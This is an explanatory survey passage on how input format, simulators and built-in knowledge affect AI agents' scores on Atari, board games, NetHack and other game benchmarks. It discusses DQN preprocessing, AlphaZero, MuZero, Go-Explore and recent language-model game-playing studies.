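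Some prior knowledge is tied to words more than to pictures. *Beyond Perception Errors* (Alam, 2026) gave 14 vision-language models images of finished board games and asked who had won. The models were right 67.1% of the time under the normal rules but only 52.5% when the rules were reversed, for example so that three in a row loses. Guessing would give 50%. Replacing the pieces with random letters hardly changed these results. When Alam called the winner "KAP" and the loser "POM", the models scored 65.4% under the normal rules and 63.1% under the reversed rules. Explaining that KAP was the favourable outcome restored most of the gap.

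The substitute names can themselves hurt a model's performance. In tests for *Lomekwi* (2026), pronounceable nonsense words led Claude Opus to invent a fantasy game with a "rune-sphere" that did not exist, while random strings made it lose track of its items. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that the model QwQ-32B's accuracy on a disguised block-stacking puzzle ranged from 5% to 47% depending on the replacement names. A drop in performance after one relabelling is therefore a poor estimate of how much a model relied on prior knowledge. Researchers need to test several sets of names, and preferably include a player that ignores names altogether.

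*Learn2Play Bench* (2026) uses newly written text games instead of disguised ones, with hidden rules that contradict common sense. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch helps the player get promoted and working hard does not. People played the same games, so they could not rely on their usual expectations either. The language models sometimes learned the rules from experience but still struggled to turn them into a good strategy.

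## Does an Atari score change if the agent reads memory or objects instead of pixels?

Atari researchers have given agents the console's memory or a list of named objects instead of the screen. Raw memory has raised scores in some games and lowered them in others. Accurate lists of objects have usually raised scores, because the agent doesn't have to learn to identify the objects itself.

### One interface for dozens of games

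Bellemare and colleagues built the Arcade Learning Environment to test general ability. They argued that researchers who test on a handful of problems tend to tune their methods to those problems, so the results don't show how much expert work it would take to move a method to a new one. Atari games partly avoid this problem because there are more than 500 of them, they differ widely, and people with no interest in AI research designed them. Every game uses the same interface, so a researcher can run the same agent on all of them without writing new code.

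Bellemare and colleagues tuned their agents' settings on five games and then tested the agents on 50 others picked at random. They wrote that researchers should ideally run the test games only once and change nothing afterwards. Each agent still learned each test game from scratch, over 5,000 rounds of practice. A good average on this test therefore shows that a learning method works in many games, but not that a trained agent can play a game it has never seen.

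### The screen against 128 bytes

An Atari screen has 160 by 210 pixels, each in one of 128 colours. The console's working memory has only 128 bytes but holds nearly all of the game's state, so it is a much smaller and more complete input than the screen. It may still be hard for agents to use because the bytes have no labels. One may hold the height of the ball and the next the number of lives, and an agent can only learn this by playing.

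Bellemare and colleagues compared four ways of describing the screen with one way of describing the memory. All five agents used the same learning method, which estimates the value of each action by adding up weights for yes-or-no features. One screen method, for example, recorded which colours appeared in each tile of a coarse grid. The memory method used all 1,024 bits and every pair of bits as features. The table gives average scores for five of the games.

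| Game | Best screen method | Memory | Random play | Human beginner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 987 | 943 | 288 | 620 |
| Seaquest | 665 | 594 | 108 | 156 |
| Boxing | 16 | 44 | −1 | −2 |
| H.E.R.O. | 6,459 | 3,281 | 712 | 6,087 |
| Zaxxon | 3,365 | 304 | 0 | 820 |

Picking the best of four screen methods for each game favours the screen, but the memory agent also had no clear advantage over the strongest single screen method. Across all 55 games, it did significantly better in 20 and significantly worse in 29. This surprised Bellemare and colleagues, who concluded that the image has a structure that is hard to extract from the bits. For example, an object's position is 01111111 in binary at 127 and 10000000 one pixel further on, at 128, so two neighbouring positions on the screen have no bit in common.

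The screen method that tried to detect objects did worst. It did reasonably well in the five games used for tuning and much worse in the others. Its designers built in the idea that a screen consists of objects, but the method did not detect objects reliably enough to make use of that idea.

In *Learning from the memory of Atari 2600*, Sygnowski and Michalewski (2016) repeated the comparison with neural networks. They used DQN's learning method to train one network on the screen and others on the memory, with each byte given as a single number instead of eight separate bits.

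| Input | Breakout | Seaquest | Bowling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen, neural network | 213 | 1,808 | 54 |
| Memory, larger neural network | 178 | 2,680 | 66 |
| Memory, the 2012 method | 4 | 594 | 29 |

The network that read memory scored lower than the pixel network in Breakout and higher in Seaquest. Changing the learning method affected scores far more than changing the input, so the poor results of 2012 were mostly not caused by using memory as input. These are the best scores from training runs that fluctuated a lot, and the Breakout scores were about 30% lower when Sygnowski and Michalewski retested the networks.

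They also tried networks that received both the screen and the memory. Despite the extra information, the best of these scored 144 in Breakout and 1,700 in Seaquest, lower than networks that received either input alone. *Marti-5* (2025) still describes agents as usually learning better from the screen, because positions in an image are explicit.

### What DQN received

DQN (deep Q-network) estimates how much reward will follow each possible action, and the agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate. DeepMind introduced it in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) and published a stronger version in 2015. Software processed the pixels before they reached the network, though people often say DQN learned from raw pixels. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) lists most of the processing steps, and each reflects something a person knew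 about the console or its games.

1. Shrunken greyscale frames. The software turns each colour image into a grey one of 84 by 84 pixels, which reduces 100,800 numbers to 7,056. This assumes that colour and fine detail rarely matter, although Bellemare and colleagues had noted that most games use a few colours to distinguish important objects.
2. Merged frames. The console sometimes draws an object only in every second frame, as it does with the shots in Space Invaders. The software takes the brighter value of each pixel from two successive frames, so that nothing disappears. Whoever added this step knew how the hardware worked.
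3. Frame skipping. The agent chooses an action on every fourth frame, and the software repeats it in between. That gives 15 decisions a second instead of 60, on the assumption that no game needs faster reactions.
4. Stacked frames. A single image of Pong shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving. The network therefore receives the last four images together, which cover about a quarter of a second. *The act of remembering* (2020) supplied only one frame on purpose, to create a task that requires memory.
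5. Clipped rewards. During training, every gain counts as +1 and every loss as −1. This allows the same settings to work in games with very different scoring, but the agent can no longer tell a small gain from a large one. In Ms. Pac-Man, a dot is worth 10 points and a ghost at least 200, and both count as 1.
6. Loss of a life as an ending. The training software treats each lost life as the end of the game, which is a hint that dying is bad.
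7. The action set. The joystick and button allow 18 actions, but many games use fewer. Breakout needs 4 and Bowling 6. An agent that receives the short list already knows which actions do nothing, and this is knowledge about one particular game.
8. Retraining. DeepMind used the same network design, learning method and settings for all seven games in the 2013 paper, but trained a new network for each. A network that had mastered Breakout could not play Pong.

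Most of this knowledge concerns the console rather than any single game, so it is modest compared with a written strategy, but it can still change a score a great deal. When Sygnowski and Michalewski held each action for 30 frames, or half a second, in Seaquest, the score of their smaller memory network rose from 1,360 to 2,093, while that of the larger one fell from 2,680 to 2,044. In Breakout, holding actions that long is disastrous because the paddle cannot follow the ball. Someone chose the standard value of four frames as a compromise after seeing the games.

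### Sticky actions

In the original Atari software, the same moves from the same start always produced the same game, so an agent could in principle score well by memorising one good sequence of moves and ignoring the screen. To prevent this, Machado and colleagues recommended sticky actions, where at each step there is a 25% chance that the software repeats the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. If a memorised route depends on 20 changes of direction at exact moments, the chance that none of them comes late is 0.75^20, or about 0.3%.

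Machado and colleagues also recommended ending an episode only when the game is over and letting agents choose among all 18 actions in every game. These rules remove two of the hints in DQN's pipeline, but researchers have adopted them unevenly. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) still treats a lost life as the end of an episode during training.

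### The human-normalised score

A score of 500 can be excellent in one Atari game and worse than random play in another. To average across games, researchers usually convert each score to a percentage:

```
human-normalised score = 100 × (agent − random) / (human − random)
```

Random play scores 0% and the reference human scores 100%. Bellemare and colleagues had considered including human scores in their own scale but were concerned that people often don't try to maximise their score and that they benefit from prior knowledge a general-purpose agent lacks.

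Another problem is which human to use as the reference. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) lists one agent that scored 1,065 points in the maze game Amidar, where random play earns about 6. Its table applies the formula with three different people as the reference.

| Reference | Points in Amidar | The agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary players | 115 | about 970% |
| The usual expert | 1,720 | about 62% |
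| World record | about 104,000 | about 1% |

(*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* gives the expert's score as 7,128, but that score is from a different game, Alien.) The agent is the same in every row, but one could call it superhuman or hopeless depending on the row. In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) proposed human world records as the baseline and argued that earlier claims of superhuman play might be wrong. They also found that small changes to the test, such as to the maximum playing time, can change scores a lot, and they published a fixed set of rules called SABER.

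By 2020, learning programs had outscored the human expert normally used for comparison in all 57 games of the standard set. Measured against world records, the strongest agents in the 2021 review reached a median of only about 50%, even with training on up to 10 billion frames. A world record is the best result of many people who may have practised one game for years, so it is useful for testing whether an agent plays better than any human but is a poor estimate of how well a person normally plays.

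### Named objects

*OCAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2023) added a third kind of observation to the Arcade Learning Environment. Its software can read the console's memory and return a list of the game's objects, such as a ball, a paddle and an enemy, with their positions and sizes. This symbolic interface contains hand-coded knowledge, because people had to work out for each game which bytes describe which object. An agent that receives the list no longer has to find the objects or learn that they exist.

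An agent that doesn't have to process images may have little left to learn, depending on the game. *Playing Atari with Six Neurons*, by Cuccu, Togelius and Cudré-Mauroux, separated image processing from decision-making to study how complex each task is. As the title suggests, a very small network can be enough to make the decisions.

### What the trained agents had learned

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* tested whether agents with high Atari scores understood their games. The researchers changed values in the console's memory to create more than 200 variations of 33 games, most of them easier than the original. In one version of Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, the cars stand still. In a version of Kangaroo, the monkeys and falling coconuts are gone, so the mother can walk safely to her joey.

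About 130 people each practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played that game and one variation of it. People did better on the variation in 13 of the 15 games compared, slightly worse in Bank Heist, and clearly worse in Ms. Pac-Man, where the maze had changed. The trained agents mostly did worse on the variations. IMPALA, the most robust of the agents that learned from pixels, lost more than half of its performance in 10 of the 15 games, and the other pixel-based agents lost more.

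In Pong, agents had learned to use the opponent's paddle to decide where to move their own, because that paddle always follows the ball and its height is a good clue to the ball's height. When the researchers made the opponent stand still after returning the ball, which should make the game easier, the agents' scores fell. The shortcut works in the original game, so the problem did not show in the training score. In Kangaroo, the agents had learned to fight enemies more than to rescue the joey.

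Agents that received objects were only partly better. Colour changes hardly affected them, since they don't rely on colour. One type, which decides using readable rules about objects, lost less than 30% in 9 of the 15 games. But all the object-based agents performed much worse when the rules of play changed. A list of objects also includes the opponent's paddle, so an agent can learn the same shortcut from it.

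The comparison with people is somewhat unfair to the agents, because people had 15 minutes to get used to the changed game, while the agents could no longer learn. The result is still strong evidence that an agent can score highly without understanding the game, because a player who understood Freeway could cross a road full of parked cars without practice.

### Vision-language models

Vision-language models can play Atari without any training on the games, which allows a cleaner test of the interface. *See, Symbolize, Act* (Baghel and Chopra, 2026) tested three models on the same games with different inputs: the picture alone, the picture with an exact list of objects from OCAtari, or the list alone. Each cell gives the average scores in Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders.

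| Model | Picture | Picture and objects | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −16 / 0 / 80 | −1 / 12 / 175 | −14 / 0 / 90 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −7 / 7 / 95 | −1 / 12 / 170 | −12 / 3 / 95 |
| GPT-4o | −5 / 7.5 / 130 | −3 / 13 / 185 | −14 / 0 / 105 |

Adding the list raised every score. Claude Sonnet 4 looked by far the weakest of the three models without it, but all three were nearly equal once they had it. A ranking based on pictures alone would mostly have measured how well the models could see. The list was not enough without the picture, though. This may be partly because the printed example of the prompt gives positions and sizes but no speeds, and the models had no instructions on how to play. The experiment was small, with two runs of 600 frames per condition.

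When the models had to list the objects themselves, their scores depended on how accurately they did so. Claude Sonnet 4 detected objects fairly accurately and scored 12 in Breakout, as high as with the exact list. GPT-4o missed or misplaced most objects, and its Space Invaders score fell from 130 to 65. An inaccurate list was worse than no list, much as with the unreliable object detector of 2012.

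*AtariBench* (Fu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 20 games with pixels as the main input. Each model also received written instructions for the game and a notice whenever it scored or lost a life. The game paused while the model thought, and each run lasted 30 seconds of game time. Networks trained on a single game were available for 16 of the 20 games and took first place in 14 of those. Among the newer models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 did best.

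The models had more trouble with movement than with recognition. On questions about short sequences of frames, Gemini 3.1 Pro identified objects and their positions perfectly but was right about the direction of movement only 60% to 69% of the time. In one Breakout game, it said the ball was moving down and to the right when the ball was moving down and to the left, and then moved the paddle the wrong way. DQN had solved this problem by stacking frames and training on millions of them. The models also received earlier frames, but these sometimes led to mistakes. In 28 cases with errors about where things were, the models repeated such an error 11 times when given the history again and only 3 times when given the current frame alone.

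This weakness may not last. GPT-5.6 Sol, which Fu and colleagues used to analyse failures, not to play, answered 93% of the movement questions correctly, compared with 74% for the best model that played. The strongest models of late 2026 are newer than any model in the test.

### Programs that write programs

A language model can also write a program that plays the game. In *Code to Control*, Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5 lists of objects from OCAtari, including each object's speed, and had it write a short Python program for each of six games. After each attempt, the model saw a record of how the program had played and revised it, up to 20 times. In Pong, an early version moved the paddle to the ball's current height and kept arriving late. The model changed one line so that the paddle aimed at the ball's position five steps ahead, and reduced the error the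 program tolerated. The score rose from −8 to +18, out of a maximum of 21. The same model scored −17 when it chose every move itself.

The programs beat PPO, a standard method that learns by trial and error, in all six games when PPO had 100,000 steps of practice, and in three when it had 20 million. The reported scores come from the best single games, so they overstate how well the programs usually played, since 72% of games scored below the best earlier game in the same run. The object list also helped the programs a lot, because predicting the ball takes one line of code if the program receives the ball's position and speed as numbers.

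*Learning Beyond Gradients* (Weng, 2026) gives the most direct recent answer to whether the input matters. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, with the model GPT-5.4, wrote programs for all 57 standard games, three times with the screen as input and three times with memory as input. The prompt told Codex not to use neural networks or read the games' code. The table gives median human-normalised scores.

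| Steps of play | Programs reading the screen | Programs reading memory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 32% | 26% |
| 9.7 million | 81% | 59% |

Two versions of PPO reached 88% and 92% after 10 million steps. As in 2012, the screen was the better input, although the player was now a program written by a language model. One likely reason is that a model learns from text about Breakout what the ball looks like, but not which byte holds its position.

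Weng's separate work on Breakout shows how pixels and memory can support each other. Codex first found the ball, paddle and bricks by their colours on the screen, then searched the memory for bytes that changed in the same way. The resulting program reached the maximum score of 864. Codex later replaced the memory reading with image processing and reached 864 again after only 14,504 further steps. It needed so few because the strategy already existed and only the part that reads the game had to change.

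These scores don't account for the computing power that Codex used, and the model knew the name of each game and probably a good deal about it. Weng also switched off sticky actions, which are designed to make fixed routes fail. This matters for at least one result, the 400 points in Montezuma's Revenge, which the program scored by replaying a fixed route of 86 steps, each several key presses long, with almost no reaction to the screen.

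## What changes when the agent is given the rules of the game?

Codex's fixed route through Montezuma's Revenge worked because, with sticky actions off, the game always responded to the same moves in the same way. Knowing in advance how a game will respond helps an agent in any game, and the surest way to give it that knowledge is a simulator. An agent with a simulator needs far fewer moves in the real game. Whether it also ends up playing better depends on how much practice the agents without one get.

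### Trying moves in a copy of the game

Planning means working out where several possible moves would lead before playing one. People do this in their heads. A program with a simulator, which is a copy of the game, loads the current state into it, tries a move, looks at the result, then goes back and tries another. In the real game, it plays only the move that turned out best.

In an invented puzzle, a room has five buttons and a locked door, and the door opens when the player presses three particular buttons in the right order. Nothing visible happens after the first or second press. If the order is wrong, the buttons reset after the third. There are 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 possible orders.

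An agent that can test all 60 orders in an exact copy of the room then needs 3 presses in the real one. Without the copy, the best it can do is try the orders one by one without repeating any. The right order is equally likely to come up on any attempt from the 1st to the 60th, so the agent needs 30.5 attempts on average, or about 92 presses.

| Agent | Average presses in the real room |
|---|---|
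| Knows the order, or can test orders in a copy | 3 |
| Tries each order once | about 92 |
| Guesses at random and keeps no record | 180 |
| Sees a light after each correct press, and wrong presses do nothing | 7.5 |

The agent with 3 presses and the agent with 92 both play perfectly given what they have, so the difference between them comes only from the copy of the game that the first agent was given. That agent may also have pressed 92 buttons on average, but it did so in the simulator, where presses aren't counted. This matters for any benchmark that scores agents by their number of moves, and is one reason ARC-AGI-3 keeps its rules hidden.

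The copy helps only if it contains the right order. If the real room randomizes the order for each game, an agent with a perfect description of how the buttons work still needs about 92 presses. A saved copy of a running game usually gives the agent both the rules and the hidden state, which are different kinds of help.

### AlphaZero: search with the real rules

Chess has no hidden state, but it has too many possible continuations for a program to try them all. A planning program must therefore both choose which moves to look at and judge unfinished positions. For decades the best chess programs did this with knowledge from human experts. Stockfish, one of the strongest, used a book of openings, a table of perfect endgame moves, and hand-written measures of features such as king safety and pawn structure.

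*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced DeepMind's AlphaZero, which replaced all of this with a neural network. The network takes a position and returns a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result, between −1 for a loss and +1 for a win.

1. Starting from the current position, it follows a line of moves in the simulator. At each step it prefers moves that the network rates as likely, that have led to good positions so far and that it has seldom tried.
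2. When it reaches a position it has not looked at before, the network evaluates that position, and the estimate counts towards every move on the line.
3. During training it repeats this 800 times for each move, then usually plays one of the moves it explored most.

AlphaZero trains by playing against itself. Its network learns to predict which moves the search will favour and who will win. A better network improves the search, which then gives the network better examples to learn from.

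Silver and colleagues' program depends on being given the rules. They list perfect knowledge of the rules among what they supplied, and the search uses it to work out the position after each move, recognise the end of a game and score it. They also designed the inputs and outputs around the rules, including details such as whether a player may still castle, and shaped the network to fit the grid of the board. Finally, they supplied the typical number of legal moves, which sets how much the program experiments, and a limit on the length of games.

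AlphaZero outperformed Stockfish after four hours of training, though it used 5,000 of Google's AI chips to generate games. In 100 games against Stockfish, it won 28, drew 72 and lost none. It beat Elmo, a champion program at shogi (Japanese chess), by 90 wins to 8 with 2 draws, and it won 60 of 100 games of Go against an earlier DeepMind program that had trained for three days. It examined about 80,000 chess positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

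Silver and colleagues describe AlphaZero as learning tabula rasa, with "no domain knowledge except the game rules". The rules are a large exception, as Marcus had already complained about the earlier Go programs. The number of training games also doesn't show how much AlphaZero used them. It played 44 million training games of chess, but for every move in those games it ran 800 simulations, using the rules to get the correct position after each simulated move.

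Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) calls the result a general learning method but notes that a network trained on shogi cannot play Go well.

### MuZero: search with learned rules

Two years later DeepMind took the rules out of the search. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) describe MuZero, which searches in much the same way as AlphaZero but has to predict what its moves will do. It uses three learned functions:

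- The first turns the recent observations, such as the last few boards or screens, into a list of numbers called the hidden state.
- The second takes a hidden state and a possible move, and returns the next hidden state and the reward it expects.
- The third does the job of AlphaZero's network. It returns move probabilities and an estimate of the future result, but it works from the hidden state, not from a board.

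To train MuZero's three functions, the software takes part of a game MuZero has played and runs the model five moves ahead, following the moves MuZero made. It then adjusts all three functions together so that their predictions come closer to the rewards, results and search choices from the game. The hidden state only has to contain whatever helps with these predictions. It doesn't have to look like a chessboard, and the software never checks whether the board could be redrawn from it.

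| What the search needs to know | AlphaZero | MuZero |
|---|---|---|
| What follows from a move | The rules give the exact new position | The network predicts a new hidden state |
| Which moves are legal | The rules list them for every position in the search | The game lists them for the current position only |
| Whether the game is over and who won | The rules decide | The network estimates, and the search may run on past the end |

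AlphaZero is given the rules of the game, while MuZero learns its own model. In Go, MuZero became slightly stronger than AlphaZero, even though its network did less computing per position. In chess and shogi it matched AlphaZero. Schrittwieser and colleagues also gave both programs up to 10 seconds per move in Go, about 100 times as long as in training, and searching with the learned model still worked as well as searching with the real rules. They compared strength after training, so the results don't show how much practice the rules would have saved.

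MuZero could also play Atari, for which AlphaZero was never designed. The table gives median human-normalised scores over 57 games.

| Agent | Frames of play per game | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| R2D2, the previous best | 37.5 billion | 1,921% |
| MuZero | 20 billion | 2,041% |
| LASER, the best earlier agent with little practice | 200 million | 431% |
| MuZero, version for limited practice | 200 million | 731% |

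R2D2 and LASER learn without any model of the game. At 60 frames a second, 20 billion frames is more than ten years of continuous play and 200 million is about 39 days, so even the smaller number is much more practice than any person would do.

Looking ahead mattered less in Atari than in Go. The trained program's Atari scores stopped improving at about 100 simulations per move, and it played well with only one, which amounts to no planning. Schrittwieser and colleagues suspect this is because the model was less accurate for Atari. Planning did help during training. When they removed the search in Ms. Pac-Man and trained the same network with a method closer to DQN's, it learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score.

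EMPA and MuZero both learned their own simulators, but MuZero needed an enormous amount of practice. EMPA needed far less because its programmers had restricted the rules it could consider, which MuZero's designers did not do.

#### What MuZero still received

Schrittwieser and colleagues say that MuZero matched AlphaZero "without any knowledge of the game rules". This is true within the search, with some qualifications.

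MuZero received the list of legal moves in the current position, so it could never play an illegal one. It had no such list for the later positions in its search, but the network quickly learned to give almost no probability to moves that never occurred in its games. It also played every training game on software that applied the rules correctly and reported the winner. Together these are a lot of help, though much less than having a simulator that can calculate positions 20 moves ahead during search.

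MuZero's input for board games had nearly the same form as AlphaZero's, with a separate layer for each type of piece. For chess, the designers gave MuZero the last 100 positions instead of 8 so that it could predict draws. Choosing 100 relied on knowing the rule that a game is drawn after 50 moves by each side without a capture or pawn move. The designers also in effect told the program whether it was playing a board game or an Atari game, because the board-game version ran 800 simulations per move and was set up for a reward only at the end, while the Atari version ran 50 and was set up for rewards throughout.

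### Competitions with and without the rules

AlphaZero and MuZero benefited from months of work by their designers and enormous amounts of practice on each game. Competitions on unfamiliar games test how much the rules help an agent without either advantage.

In General Game Playing, a competition that began in 2005, organisers send each program the rules of a game in a formal, logic-based language, and the program has to play without human help. A conventional program can execute these rules exactly and so build its own simulator of the game. Language models are less reliable at this. In tests by Świechowski and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro got about a quarter of positions wrong after only five moves. An agent that makes such errors cannot plan much further ahead, even with the complete rules.

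The General Video Game AI competition, which started in 2014, does nearly the reverse. Its games are small two-dimensional arcade games and puzzles, written in the same language as EMPA's games. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning for General Video Game AI* (2018), agents typically never see the files that define the games. In the planning tracks they get a simulator instead. They also get the game state in an abstract form, so they don't need to interpret images (*Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks*, 2018). The organisers wanted to stop entrants from tailoring their programs to a few famous games, so they tested the programs on games the entrants had not seen.

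The learning track, which ran in 2017 and 2018, removed the simulator. *Shallow decision-making analysis in General Video Game Playing* (2018) explains that a planning agent can try out a sequence of actions before choosing, while a learning agent has to proceed by trial and error. Each learning agent had five minutes to practise on the first three levels of each game, and the organisers ranked it by its results on further levels.

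The winner of the learning track was a simple implementation of Q-learning, the older method that DQN builds on. For comparison, the organisers ran OLETS, a planning agent that had access to the simulator, on the 2018 games. *General Video Game AI* (2018) highlights that a sample DQN agent beat OLETS on one level of one game, which suggests that OLETS did better nearly everywhere else.

That gap reflects both the missing simulator and the five-minute limit on practice. DQN played Frostbite badly even after weeks of practice, so it is unlikely to do well after five minutes. MuZero's results suggest that much of the planner's lead would disappear with enough practice. But unlimited practice would defeat the purpose of the competition, which was to test how well agents cope with a new game.

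### Returning to saved states

An agent that can't look ahead can still get part of the benefit of a simulator if it can save and reload the game. Suppose the room with the five buttons lies 500 moves into a game and a wrong order kills the player. An agent that must restart after every failure needs about 15,300 moves on average. If it can save at the door and reload, it needs about 590. Reloading gives the agent no information about the buttons, but the agent no longer has to replay the first 500 moves after each mistake.

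In *First return, then explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020) built a learning method called Go-Explore on this idea. They argue that learning programs explore badly because they forget how to reach promising places, or because random moves on the way keep them from getting back. Go-Explore avoids both problems by keeping an archive of places it has visited. It picks a place from the archive, restores the saved game state, makes 100 mostly random moves, adds any new places to the archive and repeats.

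The program has to decide when two screens show the same place. In the basic version, it shrinks each image to a coarse grey picture and treats identical pictures as one place. This requires no knowledge of any particular game.

The search produces a sequence of moves that worked once, in a game that always responds the same way to the same moves. To get a player that could handle variation, Ecoffet and colleagues then trained a network with sticky actions to imitate the best sequences and improve on them. They also tested the network with sticky actions and without saved states. In Montezuma's Revenge it averaged 43,791 points, compared with 11,618 for the best earlier method and 4,753 for an average person.

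Another version of the program used hand-coded knowledge. It identified a place by the room, the hero's position, the level and the keys held, rather than by comparing pictures. Small hand-written programs extracted these facts from the screen. The search also favoured higher levels and, among visits to the same spot, those with the most keys. The average score rose to 1,731,645, above the human world record of 1.2 million, and only the time limit stopped it from going higher. An earlier version, in *Go-Explore* (2019), had reached 666,474 with the same kind of knowledge and beaten programs that learned from human demonstrations.

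In a last experiment, the program could not use saved states. It had to return to each place by playing, using a network it trained for that purpose. Sticky actions were on throughout.

| Montezuma's Revenge, average score | No knowledge of the game | Room, position, keys and level |
|---|---|---|
| Can restore saved states while training | 43,791 | 1,731,645 |
| Has to travel back by playing | no result (best other method: 11,618) | 97,728 |

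Ecoffet and colleagues conclude that Go-Explore's success doesn't come only from restoring states, and its score of 97,728 points without restoring them is good evidence for that. In the table, knowing a few facts about the game multiplied the score by about 40, and saved states multiplied it by about 18. The figure for saved states is probably too high, since the program without them was still improving when its training stopped. In Pitfall, another game with few rewards, the same facts raised the score from 6,954 to 102,571, which is close to the maximum.

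In Montezuma's Revenge, the difficulty lies in finding out what matters. A list containing the room, the position and the keys gives the agent that information, though it is much less than a strategy. Whoever wrote the list already understood that the game is about exploring rooms and collecting keys. The human players in Dubey's study brought the same understanding to a similar game.

### A winning path through NetHack

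In November 2026 the software company Antithesis applied search to NetHack on a much larger scale. Antithesis sells a system that looks for bugs by running a customer's program in very many ways, and has used games to develop it since the company's early days. Ryan, Khan and Wilson (2026), in *Beating the frontier on NetHack*, report that the system finds a winning path within five minutes on nearly 80% of NetHack seeds, with a median time of under two minutes where it succeeds. A seed is the number that starts the game's random number generator, and it fixes how the dungeon and the dice will turn out if the player makes the same moves.

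This is the company's account of its own product. The result is impressive for a game that very few programs had ever won, but finding a winning path through search is different from winning in a single attempt. A player on a public server gets one life, while a search can fail any number of times in the same dungeon and needs to succeed only once. The closest equivalent in Go-Explore is the search phase, before the network learned to play under changing conditions.

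Antithesis explained how its system moves through a game in an earlier post about a different game, *What's the hardest part of the original NES Castlevania?*. The software picks a state in a little-explored part of the game, takes the inputs that led there and adds a few random ones, much like Go-Explore. The engineers decided that a good state in Castlevania was one with time left on the clock and full health. A run can be repeated only if the game behaves identically every time. Wilson, the company's chief executive, writes that a system with this property is the minimum needed to beat NetHack.

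The NetHack system also contains strategy from people, AI models or both. Ryan and colleagues describe it as a way of partly specifying a task and letting search fill in the rest, and they credit the speed of the wins to capable AI agents using the tool. The 80% therefore reflects the search, the written part of the strategy and whatever the AI agents knew about NetHack, and we can't separate their contributions from that figure alone. Ryan and colleagues are right that their system wins much more consistently than GPT-6 Astra or the older bots, which they say depended on lucky dungeons and easier characters. The comparison would be fairer if those players had also been able to search each dungeon for five minutes.

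An earlier NetHack bot shows how much an agent can gain from knowing the hidden state alone. In 2019, a program called SWAGGINZZZ won even with the weak Tourist character by predicting the random number generator's output and using actions that take no game time to steer it towards the results it wanted. The developers soon closed the loophole. According to Ryan and colleagues, the win is still the fastest ever on one of the main public servers.

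### Search without knowledge of the future

A program can use a simulator and still face the same uncertainty as a person. Slay the Spire is a roguelike in which the player fights monsters with a deck of cards and adds new cards to it. Draws and rewards are random, so a copy of the game that included the random number generator would reveal which cards were coming. *Amber Eye*, by 8e9f, describes an engine that searches up to 262,000 positions before each move without access to the generator's seed or state. It can work out what each card does, but it has to plan for many possible draws, as a good human player does.

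Amber Eye learned Slay the Spire as AlphaZero learned its games, from play alone. Its network started with almost no knowledge of how the game works and trained on 13.8 million games over about a month on its creator's desktop computer. It then played 100 games on the hardest setting as a character called the Ironclad and won 90, including 19 in a row. With a sample of that size, its true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 83% to 94%. *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* (Chen, 2026) reports win rates of at most 20% for language models on the hardest setting, though these models had not practised on millions of simulated games.

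The engine's score is strong evidence of skill at this game because it played each of the 100 runs once, without taking moves back or seeing what came next. The score is weak evidence of how quickly the engine learns, because a person playing one game an hour would need more than 1,500 years to play the engine's 13.8 million games, and the engine had a simulator that correctly worked out the effect of every card from the start.

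## Why did hand-written programs beat trained networks at NetHack?

Programmers who knew NetHack wrote all of AutoAscend's instructions, whereas Amber Eye learned its game entirely from practice. The trained networks that AutoAscend beat in the 2021 competition had to use their scores to discover much of what those programmers knew, and with the methods and computers of the time they discovered little of it.

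### A new dungeon every game

Küttler and colleagues built the NetHack Learning Environment partly in response to earlier work on Atari games. They objected that Go-Explore could return to promising places only by memorising moves. In NetHack, levels are random and death is permanent, so a route that worked in one game is useless in the next. They put no limits on training, but during the test they forbid reloading a saved game or tampering with the random numbers.

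They also tested how many dungeons a network must train on to keep it from memorising them. They trained networks on sets of different sizes and tested them on 100 other dungeons. Networks trained on a small set did well in those dungeons and badly in the new ones, but the gap was narrow once the training set had at least 1,000 dungeons.

NetHack generates its levels randomly, so memorising a route to the stairs doesn't help in the next game. Some knowledge is useful in every dungeon, though. For example, hitting a monster called a floating eye is dangerous in any game because it can paralyse the hero. Players have collected thousands of such rules on the NetHack wiki, and a programmer can turn many of them into code.

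Küttler and colleagues would consider NetHack solved when an agent wins ten games in a row in unseen dungeons, with a random character each time. The longest human streak they found was 61 wins, though not necessarily with random characters. In 2020 they thought meeting that standard was out of reach for machine learning in the foreseeable future and very unlikely for a hand-written bot, so they recommended comparing agents by their scores in the meantime.

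### The 2021 NetHack Challenge

Hambro and colleagues organised the competition for the NeurIPS machine learning conference. Entrants could train an agent or write one by hand. To encourage a direct contest between the two approaches, the organisers offered one prize for the best agent that made substantial use of a neural network and another for the best agent without one.

Agents could use all 113 actions, the full keyboard, instead of the 23 in the earlier scoring task. They also had to close the game's pop-up messages themselves. The organisers changed the character's role, race, alignment and gender from game to game, so a program could not specialise in an easy character. GPT-6 Astra's win in 2026 was with a dwarven Valkyrie, according to Kenny, and the Valkyrie is one of the easier roles. In the final phase, the organisers ran each submission on 4,096 games and ranked agents by number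 of ascensions, then median score, then mean score.

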